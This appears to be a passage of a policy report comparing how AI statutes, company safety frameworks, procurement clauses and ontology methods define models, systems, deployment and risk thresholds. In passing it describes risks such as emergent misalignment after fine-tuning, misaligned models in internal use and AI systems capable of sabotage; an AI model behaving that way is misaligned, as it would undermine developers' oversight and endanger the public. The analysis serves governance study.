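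Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a threshold for either method, leaving that to policymakers. Because testing every modified model would be expensive, they suggest looking for cheaper indicators, such as the amount and variety of new data, and running experiments to find which ones predict changes in behaviour. For example, researchers could store several models' weights at 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit precision and measure how much ability each loses. Reducing precision takes almost no training compute, so it would not reach the one-third rule's threshold, however much it changed the model's behaviour.

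### Lists of techniques

Hacker and Holweg rank modifications by how deeply they customise a model. Writing prompts ranks lowest, followed by changing settings such as temperature, connecting a database of documents, and building a custom chatbot from prompts and documents. Fine-tuning ranks higher, and distillation ranks highest because it normally produces a new model. A company can easily place its modification on this list without measuring anything.

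Hacker and Holweg recognise that the ranking doesn't reliably reflect how dangerous a change is. Even a little fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes widely and unexpectedly. They therefore add a second step to the one-third rule, called consequence scanning, in which the modifier looks systematically for ways its change could cause harm. A modifier that finds a major new risk becomes a provider, however little compute it used.

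A company might fine-tune a powerful model on hate speech using a tiny fraction of the original compute. Under the one-third rule, the company would not be a provider. The original developer didn't do the fine-tuning, and a hateful chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Nobody would then have to assess the new danger under the Act's rules for powerful models.

The second step loses much of the certainty that makes a compute threshold attractive. Hacker and Holweg don't set a measurable level at which a risk becomes "major", and the modifier would make that judgment even though its own duties depend on it. Under their proposal, a company could also become a model provider by adding some kinds of prompts or document databases. Neither changes the model's weights, so this applies the word "model" to risks that arise in the system. For a database of outdated maintenance manuals, they themselves conclude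 that liability law is the better remedy, because the tests required of model providers might not reveal the error.

Consequence scanning is more useful for fine-tuning, where the modifier has changed the model. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model so that testers can run both versions on the same prompts. If only the fine-tuned version produces hate speech, the modification is the likely cause. A regulator can check that result without relying on the modifier's own assessment.

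## How do AI companies' safety policies define what they cover?

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023 and OpenAI followed three months later, nearly two years before California passed SB 53. Each developer decides which abilities would make a model dangerous and chooses its own terms, so the terms vary between companies and differ from those in the statutes.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April 2026, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) from February 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), but two weeks later it still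 used the 2025 version to classify a new model, Astra.

OpenAI has a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and the EU. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* describes when OpenAI must update its reports under the framework. The EU's own terms are in the Safety and Security chapter of the code of practice, whose drafting groups were led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025).

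| Document | What the company assesses | Internal use | What prompts a new assessment | Key terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | models, though some thresholds refer to "AI systems" | only models with significantly greater risks than those already analysed | a cycle of 3–6 months; a significantly more capable release; a riskier internal model | defines "highly capable", but not "model", "system" or "deployment" |
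| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | models and agents, including what they can do with tools | covered for "Critical" capabilities and major new agents | a new frontier model; a large gain in capability; a significant change in how people can use a model | defines "severe harm" and its capability thresholds |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | models that the Californian and EU rules cover | covered, as Californian law requires | further training that changes capabilities; riskier integrations; a six-monthly check | uses legal compute thresholds |
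| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | frontier AI models | covered in part since version 3.0 | signs that a model has reached a set capability level | has a glossary |
| EU code of practice | models with systemic risk, in light of the systems around them | covered throughout the model's lifecycle | material changes in capabilities, use or integrations; a six-monthly check for the most capable models | has a glossary and relies on the AI Act |

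Microsoft also assesses models. It tracks "a model's ability" to give significant help to someone developing a chemical weapon, for example.

### How much harm counts?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The thresholds in the state laws start at roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and says it is not adopting a statutory definition. Its examples are existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems.

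Suppose a model could help someone poison a town's water supply and kill 300 people. That could count as a catastrophic risk under California law, but the harm would be too small for OpenAI's definition and probably for Anthropic's.

A definition can also remove a whole category of risk. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tracks a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't meet these criteria and stopped tracking it. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that some aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but did not accept that this excused OpenAI from dealing with it.

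Five months later, Google DeepMind instead expanded what its framework covers. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 added models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes contexts. OpenAI has since had to address manipulation again because the EU's code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess. OpenAI (2026) includes it in the Frontier Governance Framework.

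### Tools and internal use

OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, classifies Astra as the company's first model with a Critical capability in cybersecurity. This means that "with the right tools and access" Astra can find new software weaknesses and devise attacks on many well-defended targets without human direction at each stage. Tools are part of the system rather than the model, so OpenAI is rating the model by what an agent built on it could do. A developer that tested the same weights without tools would probably rate them lower.

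One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on where people use the AI. It covers systems that are "highly relied on", have extensive access to sensitive assets and could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results. The same model might be below this threshold in a customer's chatbot but above it inside Anthropic, where it could influence the training of later models.

The companies' policies also differ in when they cover internal use. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before deployment for a High capability and during development for a Critical one, "irrespective of deployment plans". Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every publicly deployed model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that it could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well beyond those in an earlier report. At a minimum, this includes any internal model that does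 large-scale, fully autonomous research.

If Anthropic gave 500 engineers a new model but required them to approve each of its changes, the model might not count as fully autonomous. Whether the report covered it would then depend on Anthropic's own view of the risk. For internal models that do qualify, Anthropic also promises a separate analysis within 30 days. That period starts when Anthropic determines that a model qualifies, not when engineers start using it.

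A company could easily make the rule broader. For example, a framework text hosted by METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, covers frontier models "that we develop, make available on the market, or use" and provides for risk reports on internal use.

### A threshold that no single model met

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. It is also met if the pace of AI progress doubles and automated research is plausibly a major cause.

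Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If capabilities normally improve ninefold a year, measured as the equivalent increase in training resources, the doubled pace would be 81-fold a year (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the actual pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic based this statement on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic assessed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner notes that both statements can be true because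 the filing concerns the company's progress and the card concerns one model.

Anthropic's policy defines a "highly capable" model as one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. But that threshold concerns a rate of progress, which isn't a property of any one model, so it is unclear whether the November determination made any existing Claude model highly capable. This matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge its conclusions.

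Read literally, the rule doesn't require a review of Mythos 5.2. But its purpose is to get outside scrutiny once AI research starts to accelerate dramatically, which suggests one should be required. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decides how to interpret the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can demand a review even if the definition doesn't apply.

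In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the outside reviewer METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But it differed from Anthropic in thinking it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic's public report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted version, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards the threshold not having been crossed. Because this figure is so close to 2, whether the models crossed the threshold depends heavily on how Anthropic measures progress.

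### What the EU's code requires

According to the European Commission, the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. Signatories use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

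The chapter applies to models, not systems. But it requires signatories to consider the software a model is likely to run in and the computing power available to it, because these affect what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

This can change when a company has to act. Suppose a developer connects a model to customers' bank accounts without retraining it. Under the code, the developer may have to update its report because the new integration has changed the risk. Anthropic's policy requires a separate analysis of a public release only if the model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. Anthropic could reasonably conclude that the same weights with a new connection don't meet that test, and wait until its next regular report to address the change.

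Under the code, each company that signs still sets its own tiers of risk, based on measurable capabilities, and decides which tiers are acceptable.

### How a company's definition becomes enforceable

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a developer promises in its framework to get outside testing for any model that gives "significant help" with biological weapons, the developer's own wording becomes part of its legal duty. If it then skips the testing, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

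SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes under that law, which need not be its best-known policy. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025, and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework followed in May 2026. Anthropic still describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so breaking a promise in that policy would not by itself violate this requirement unless the compliance framework repeats or incorporates the promise. The company could still be liable for misleading the public, because SB 53 separately prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it.

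The two sets of documents also cover different models. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds, while its Frontier Governance Framework does. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover all its public models, with no compute threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. For these models, the voluntary policy covers more than the framework California can enforce.

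### Can a company narrow its duty by redefining a term?

SB 53 defines terms such as "frontier model" and "catastrophic risk", and developers can't change those definitions. But the law lets each developer set its own capability thresholds and decide when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. The developer can later amend both without anyone's approval. It must review its framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

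Wu (2025) reports in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* that Anthropic wrote that the law ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The word "quietly" is accurate because a developer can still abandon a commitment openly. The law's deadline is looser than Anthropic's own rule for its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it publishes each new version by the day it takes effect. A developer could probably also amend its definitions under similar laws in New York and Illinois.

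Redefining a term in a safety framework changes a company's obligations less in the EU than under SB 53. Signatories must send the AI Office their updated frameworks within five business days, with a record of what changed and why. More importantly, the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk comes from the AI Act itself, so a provider that dropped a risk from its framework would still have that duty. SB 53, by contrast, sets no general limit on how much risk a developer may take.

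When a company rewords its safety policy, it can be hard to tell whether the policy has been clarified or weakened. Until April 2025, OpenAI judged a model by its "post-mitigation score", the risk left after safeguards (OpenAI, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports that the company had promised not to release any model above "medium risk". Since then, OpenAI has rated a model's capability first and then asked whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A dangerous model with good safeguards could pass either test, but the new wording replaces a fixed maximum score with a judgment about whether the safeguards are sufficient.

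Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it loosened a commitment directly rather than by redefining a term. Under an earlier version of its policy, it could deploy or store a model only if the model was well below the next capability threshold or had the required safeguards. The current policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which the company writes it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

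The July 2026 revision is closer to a real change of definition. Suppose capabilities had been improving ninefold a year, and progress from other sources then slowed to threefold. If AI tools brought the total back to ninefold, they would have doubled the pace compared with a world without them, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). Under the revised threshold, this doesn't count, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that such a trend might simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

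That reasoning is defensible, but it allows a company to depend on AI for half its progress and remain below the threshold. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later, though, so the revision didn't delay the declaration for long.

### Why companies keep their terms flexible

Companies argue that precise rules go out of date. Microsoft wrote its framework for "flexibility and durability", so that the company can adopt better tests as they appear. Anthropic gives a similar reason for dropping lists of required controls for future models, saying it found the lists "overly rigid".

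Anthropic's policy page includes a review of the policy's first year (Anthropic, 2026). During that year, the company completed one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it says the delay led to better tests. It then clarified how to count the testing interval and extended it to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush.

Critics object that flexible terms leave the company to judge itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, praises its attention to misaligned models in internal use but concludes that it "isn’t much of a commitment", because it doesn't state how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that update, welcomes it overall but finds its new governance section thin and its external accountability limited. Anthropic concedes that developers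 may disagree about what counts as good risk assessment, and would ultimately prefer third parties to decide whether a developer's safety arguments are adequate.

Uncertainty about how to test models is a good reason to keep capability thresholds flexible, but a weaker reason to leave "deployment" undefined. A company already knows which employees are using a model and can decide in advance whether their use counts as deployment.

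## How do public buyers define the AI they buy?

A government agency that buys AI can write definitions into its contracts. These definitions determine which purchases carry extra terms, such as a right to test the product or to be told about changes.

### The White House memoranda

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memoranda directing how US federal agencies use AI (M-25-21) and how they buy it (M-25-22). According to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, both memoranda define an AI system as any software, tool or data system that operates "in whole or in part" using machine learning or other forms of AI. The wording comes from the Advancing American AI Act of 2022, not from the general definition of AI in the US Code.

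OMB's M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, applies to AI "systems or services". It covers software with an AI capability that "is integrated into another system", but excludes any "common commercial product" in which AI is embedded, such as a word processor. "Integrated" and "embedded" mean much the same, so coverage depends on the surrounding product. A chatbot is covered inside a payroll system built for one agency, but probably not inside a widely used spreadsheet program.

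M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Like the EU's high-risk category, this one depends on how the AI is used. Whether M-25-22 applies depends on the date of the purchase. According to the National Law Review, it covers solicitations issued from 180 days after the memorandum, and option periods, which are extensions an agency can choose under an existing contract.

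A third memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), covers only large language models (LLMs). It requires agencies to add terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality to every new solicitation or order for an LLM. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists several exceptions, including national security systems and models acquired under a free, open-source licence. An agency that downloads an open model for free is therefore exempt, but one that pays a company to host the same model probably isn't. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless OMB acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

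### The GSA clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies order from. In March 2026 it proposed a clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which used the same 2022 definition of an AI system as OMB. By June GSA had renamed the clause and changed it to cover the government's data "within" LLM systems. GSA announced the final version on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October.

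GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a standing departure from its own procurement regulation. The clause remains policy until GSA withdraws it or makes it permanent through formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contracting officers, who sign contracts for the government, may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to include it in its main catalogue of contracts from 6 November.

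According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause now applies when the government buys an LLM, chatbot, agentic system, "LLM-enabled document or productivity tool" or something similar. The LLM functionality must be a material feature, and government data must go into the LLM or come out of it. A fraud detector based on logistic regression would fall outside the clause, although OMB's definition of an AI system would cover it.

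GSA changed its position on embedded AI. The June draft didn't apply to AI embedded in common commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The final clause names productivity tools, the standard example of such products. The clause now doesn't apply when the contractor uses an LLM only in its own internal systems, or when the government neither requires nor accesses a product's LLM functions and those functions process no government data. This is a better test than OMB's, because a memo that leaks through a word processor's assistant does the same damage as one that leaks through a chatbot.

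The clause is less clear about whether an LLM is a model or a system. The June title shortened "Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "LLMs", which makes an LLM a system. But the final clause describes an "open-weight model" as an LLM whose parameters are public while its training code and data are not, so "LLM" there has to mean the model. How open a model is affects the duties on foreign control. Prime contractors, which deal directly with the government, don't have to pass those duties down for a "fully open model", whose training code and data are also public. Will notes that open-weight models don't get the same exception.

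### Who is responsible for a rented model?

If an integrator sells an agency a document assistant that runs on another company's model, the integrator is the prime contractor under the GSA clause and remains responsible for carrying it out. The integrator must use "best efforts" to vet its AI subcontractors and must report a material violation within 72 hours.

GSA's final clause defines a subcontractor as a supplier that processes, transmits or handles government data, so a model's developer may or may not be one. The June draft would have covered developers, operators and others throughout the supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026, *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*). Nvidia objected that duties should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. It removed the draft's definitions of "LLM developer" and three related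 roles.

If the integrator sends the agency's documents to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data, so the integrator must pass the clause down to it. If the integrator licenses the weights and runs them on its own computers, the developer never sees the documents and has no duties under the clause. This division makes sense for confidentiality but works less well for a fault in the model itself, which only the developer may be able to explain or repair.

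M-26-04 acknowledges this problem. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) quotes its statement that, when an agency buys through a third party, the information available "will depend on the willingness of the actual AI developer" to cooperate. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to limit its clause to LLM developers, apart from companies that build and run custom systems for the government, arguing that other service providers would probably be unable to comply. But an agency often has no contract with the developer, so under BSA's version, agencies would have had nobody to hold to the terms in many purchases.

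### Notice when the model changes

*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) examines the GSA clause's rule for replacing a model. Before the contractor retires or replaces a model, it must use reasonable efforts to let the agency try the successor while the old model still works. The agency should get at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. Because the rule requires only reasonable efforts, the contractor doesn't guarantee this access.

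The rule is weaker when another company decides to retire the model. The contractor has five business days to tell the agency, and must make best efforts to provide the successor once it is available. On 30 September 2026, for example, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A contractor using that model under the clause's terms would have had until 7 October to tell the agency, which would have left the agency 54 days before the retirement. If a developer gave only 20 days' notice, the agency would have fewer than 30 days to test even if the contractor complied fully.

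The contractor has a separate duty to report, within seven calendar days, any material change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or makes the output less accurate, even if the model's name stays the same. The period starts when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may have been using the worse version for months.

### The EU and the UK

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI are a voluntary template for public buyers. A community of buyers supported by the European Commission updated them in March 2025, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Following the AI Act, the clauses cover a system and its intended purpose, which the parties describe in annexes. The buyer attaches the clauses to an ordinary contract, which must still cover matters such as payment and liability.

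The UK Cabinet Office took a lighter approach in Procurement Policy Note 017 (2025). It suggests questions for bidders, including whether they used AI to write the bid and whether the product or service they are offering uses AI. The note relies on disclosure before the contract is signed and doesn't set terms for what happens afterwards.

| Terms | What they cover | AI in ordinary software | Responsible vendor | Notice of a new model |
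|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | agencies' use of AI systems | excluded if the product is common | not a vendor rule; the agency is responsible | depends on the contract |
| M-25-22 | purchase of AI systems or services | excluded if the product is common | the contractor | depends on the contract |
| M-26-04 | purchase of LLMs | depends on whether the order is for an LLM | the vendor, with the developer's help if it agrees | depends on the contract |
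| GSA clause | government data in products with a material LLM function | included | the prime contractor | 30 or 15 days to test; five business days to pass on another company's notice |
| EU model clauses | a system and its intended purpose | included if the buyer attaches the clauses | the supplier that signs | depends on the contract |
| UK note | AI in the bid, product or service | included if the buyer asks | the bidder | none |

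### An office suite that acquires an agent

Suppose a US agency orders 4,000 licences for an office suite through a GSA contract in November 2026. The suite has a word processor, email and spreadsheets, but no LLM functions. The following April, its supplier switches on an agent that reads employees' mailboxes, drafts replies and sends them. The agent runs on a model the supplier rents from another company. Nobody signs a new contract, and the price stays the same.

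| Terms | At purchase | When the agent is switched on |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-22 | not AI procurement | neither procurement nor a modification; the agency may have to look again at renewal |
| M-26-04 | not AI procurement | neither, until the agency places a new order |
| GSA clause | not AI procurement | arguably within the clause, if it is in the contract |
| EU model clauses, if a European buyer had attached them | an AI contract only if the suite contains an AI system | arguably a modification, if the agent goes beyond the agreed purpose |
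| UK note, for a British buyer | not AI procurement, if the bidder truthfully answers "no" | neither |

Under M-25-22, the suite is a common commercial product at both dates. The wording suggests that an agent that answers the mail is still merely "embedded" in a word processor, because the exclusion depends on the product and not on how much the AI does. The agency could raise this question when it decides whether to extend the contract.

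M-25-21, by contrast, covers the use of AI. If staff let the agent decide which requests for hardship payments to refuse, its output becomes the basis of a decision that affects people's rights, so it appears to be high-impact AI. But the agency could argue that the memorandum doesn't apply, because the supplier's product still fits the exclusion for common software. That exclusion was meant for products such as word processors, and using it here would be strange and bad for the applicants.

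The outcome under the GSA clause depends on whether the contracting officer included it in the contract in November. If the officer did, the clause had no effect at first because the government used no LLM functions. That reason no longer holds once the agent starts reading government email. The supplier could argue, however, that the test concerns the product "being acquired", and that the agency acquired a suite without an agent. If the officer left the clause out, the agency would need to amend the contract to add it.

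The clause's definitions cover agents better than its notice rules do. Even if the clause applies, the supplier may not have to give any warning about the agent. The 30-day test period doesn't apply, because the supplier has added a function rather than replaced a model. The seven-day notice covers only changes for the worse. Sending email without a person's approval might count as weaker "behavioral constraints", but the supplier could argue that a suite with no agent had no such constraints to weaken.

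The European buyer would have a stronger case if its annex said that the suite's AI was for drafting text, because sending the text, as an agent does, is a different function. Whether this change is also a substantial modification under the AI Act is a separate question, which matters only for high-risk systems.

### Can contracts fill the gaps in the law?

Contracts can cover companies that the state frontier AI laws don't, such as a business that builds an agent on someone else's model. If the business sells that agent to the government, it has duties under the GSA clause, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

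Zava explains that the GSA clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system as configured for its users. For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of whatever steps the system records, such as which sources the agent consulted. Zava recommends that private companies copy this structure, though few have GSA's bargaining power.

These rights belong to the agency. A person refused a hardship payment by the AI agent normally can't enforce the contract, and a company that sells nothing to the government can ignore it. The agency itself might not enforce it. Hickok (2026) criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The GSA clause gives agencies more ways to check vendors, but 30 days' access to a new model is of little use to an agency without test cases and staff to run them.

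A buyer's definitions also serve the buyer's aims, which may differ from the public's. The final GSA clause dropped most references to "unbiased AI principles", and Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will, 2026). But the government can still assess an LLM for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she doesn't know exactly what that means. Vendors can't know either, and because the government may suspend use of an LLM at any time, they have a reason to guess what officials want to hear.

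Contracts are therefore a useful addition to AI law but a poor replacement for it. Their most obvious weakness in the office-suite case is also the easiest to fix. The agency could require the supplier to leave every new AI function switched off until an official approves it in writing. This requirement would not need a definition of "agent", and the agency would know about the change before the software accessed anyone's mailbox.

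## How can definitions from different documents be compared systematically?

A lawyer can compare two definitions by reading them side by side. This soon becomes impractical with more documents, because n documents form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Four documents need six comparisons for each term, and forty need 780. Computer scientists have the same problem when they merge medical vocabularies or library catalogues, and they use a method called ontology alignment. An ontology is an explicit, software-readable list of concepts and the relations between them. An alignment states how the concepts in one ontology relate to those in another.

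### From a definition to a class

The first step is to rewrite each definition as a class, the set of all things that meet its conditions. Suppose a law regulates "selection tools" and defines them as software that ranks job applicants. The class is

S = {x : x is software, and x ranks job applicants}

Adding a requirement with "and" can only narrow the class of products a definition covers, and adding an alternative with "or" can only widen it. To find how the classes covered by two definitions relate, one can look for a product that meets one definition but not the other.

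| How the other class relates to S | Example of the other definition | Product that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| equivalent | computer programs that put candidates for a job in order | none exists on either side |
| broader | software that ranks people for any purpose | a program that ranks tenants |
| narrower | software that ranks job applicants from video interviews | a program that ranks applicants by their CVs |
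| overlapping | machine-learning software that ranks applicants or employees | a hand-written ranking formula on one side, a promotion tool on the other |
| disjoint | software that books interviews and ranks nobody | no product belongs to both |

The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* uses the same five relations to compare security requirements.

A single entry in an alignment is called a correspondence. It usually consists of two concepts, a relation and a confidence value. Neumaier, Dam and Kovac (2026), in *AIDOC-AP*, write this as a function that takes a pair of terms and returns a relation r and a number p between 0 and 1:

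g(term₁, term₂) = (r, p)

The number expresses how sure somebody is that r is the right relation, not how much the two classes have in common. Even if two definitions shared only one product in a hundred, the correspondence "overlapping, 0.99" would still be correct.

### Why close matches can't be chained

W3C's *SKOS Reference*, from the body that sets technical standards for the web, provides a common vocabulary for correspondences. SKOS stands for Simple Knowledge Organization System, and it has five mapping terms:

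- exactMatch: people can very probably use the two concepts interchangeably across a wide range of searches
- closeMatch: people can use them interchangeably in some searches
- broadMatch: the second concept is broader than the first
- narrowMatch: the second concept is narrower than the first
- relatedMatch: the concepts are associated, but neither is broader

None of the five expresses partial overlap or disjointness, which are common results of comparing laws. The test for an exact match also concerns finding information. A librarian could reasonably treat "fine" and "penalty" as an exact match, since a reader who searches for one will want results for the other, but a court might distinguish them.

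Suppose three documents define an "incident" by listing the events that count.

| Document | Events that count as an incident |
|---|---|
| Law | injury, property damage, data leak |
| Standard | property damage, data leak, service outage |
| Company policy | data leak, service outage, bad publicity |

The law and the standard share two of their three events, and so do the standard and the policy. An analyst might fairly call each pair a close match. But the law and the policy share only data leaks. Software that chained the two matches would label the policy a close match to the law, and a company that relied on this result might not report an injury.

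To avoid such "compound errors", W3C doesn't let software infer that A closely matches C because A closely matches B and B closely matches C. Among the SKOS mapping terms, only exactMatch allows that kind of inference. If B is a broadMatch for A and C is a broadMatch for B, software can't conclude that C is a broadMatch for A, although it may infer through a separate SKOS relation that C is somewhere above A in the hierarchy.

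The Web Ontology Language (OWL) is stricter than SKOS and can state that two classes have exactly the same members. Hernandez, Golpayegani and Lewis (2024), in *An Open Knowledge Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements*, preferred SKOS for AI rules because the field has many competing concepts and few worked examples to test them on. That seems right, because once someone declares two legal terms equivalent in OWL, software will apply every statement about one to the other, including statements that nobody has checked.

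### How people and programs find the matches

The cheapest method compares spelling. The Levenshtein distance counts the single-letter changes that turn one word into another, and dividing it by the length of the longer word gives a score:

similarity = 1 − distance / length

Comparing the spelling of terms is useful for listing possible matches but poor for choosing between them. "Deployer" adds two letters to "deploy", so the two words are 75% similar (1 − 2/8), yet California's "deploy" and the EU's "deployer" refer to different activities. "Learnable parameters" and "model weights" mean the same thing but have no word in common.

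Other programs compare structure. If "testing data" appears alongside "training data" and "validation data" in two glossaries, the two entries are more likely to match. Experts can also read both definitions in context, but this is slow. A language model can imitate that reading at much lower cost.

Neumaier and colleagues combined several of these methods to link their own vocabulary to six others. A program first picked candidate pairs of terms by spelling and shared words. A language model then used both definitions to classify the relation between the terms and assign a confidence score. The researchers kept only links that scored above 0.75, and experts reviewed those.

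Two measures describe how well such a process works:

precision = correct matches found / all matches proposed

recall = correct matches found / all correct matches that exist

The language model proposed 21 correspondences. The experts scored their precision at 100% for five of the vocabularies and 66% for the sixth, which had six correspondences. That implies about 19 of the 21 (90%) were correct. The model gave all 21 a confidence of at least 0.85, including the ones the experts thought wrong, so its confidence scores could not replace their review.

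Neumaier and colleagues report no recall, because nobody has a complete list of the correct matches. If there were 40, finding 19 would be a recall of 47.5%. In legal work, a missed match makes a company do some work twice, but a false match may lead it to believe it has met a duty when it hasn't, so high precision matters more than high recall. An average of the two would hide this difference.

Software can also check an alignment for contradictions. In the AI Act, high-risk AI systems are a narrower class than AI systems. If an analyst declares both to be exact matches for "AI system" in an ISO standard, the two AI Act terms also become exact matches for each other, because exact matches are transitive. This would mean that every AI system is high-risk. Hong Sun raised this pattern on a W3C mailing list and pointed out that the SKOS rules don't catch it. They forbid a pair of terms from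 being both an exact match and a broad match, but they allow exact matches that conflict with a hierarchy inside one of the documents. An analyst has to add that check separately, and an alignment with no contradictions can still be wrong.

### Ontologies built for AI rules

*An Ontology for Standardising Trustworthy AI* (Lewis, Filip and Pandit, 2021) proposes a deliberately small vocabulary with three basic classes: entities, such as a data set or a trained model; activities, such as testing; and agents, the people or organisations that may bear responsibility. These correspond roughly to the object, event and actor of a legal duty. An AI agent would be an entity in this scheme, so a program that matched terms by spelling would probably confuse the two meanings of "agent".

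The researchers applied the scheme to the ISO committee's drafts. They described the planned management standard, now ISO/IEC 42001, as 17 activities that use or produce 21 entities. They linked these to other drafts, including the life cycle in ISO/IEC 22989, where deployment is one of eight stages. The drafts were broadly consistent, but each covered only some of the management activities. Two of the three researchers helped write these standards, which gave them good access to the drafts and perhaps a favourable view of them. The comparison shows where deployment comes in the order of work, but not which event completes it.

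The Trustworthy AI Requirements ontology (TAIR), by Hernandez and colleagues, goes down to individual duties. The researchers took the 2021 draft of the AI Act and proceeded in four steps:

1. They recorded each term that the draft defined as a SKOS concept.
2. They split the articles on providers into "atomic" requirements, each of which contains a single duty.
3. They linked each requirement to the defined terms it uses.
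4. They listed separately the terms that a requirement uses and the draft doesn't define.

This produced 118 requirements, 46 defined terms and 23 undefined ones. *Ontology-based Approach for Mapping Concepts and Requirements from Regulations and Standards*, a slide presentation of the same work, compares them with 106 concepts from ISO/IEC 22989 and 25 from ISO/IEC 42001. Only six matched: AI system, risk, training data, validation data, testing data and documentation.

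Even six may be too high. The 2021 draft tied "AI system" to a list of techniques in its annex and ISO doesn't, so the two documents shared the term more than they agreed on which systems it covers. The final Act dropped that list, so the count applies to the draft and not to the law in force.

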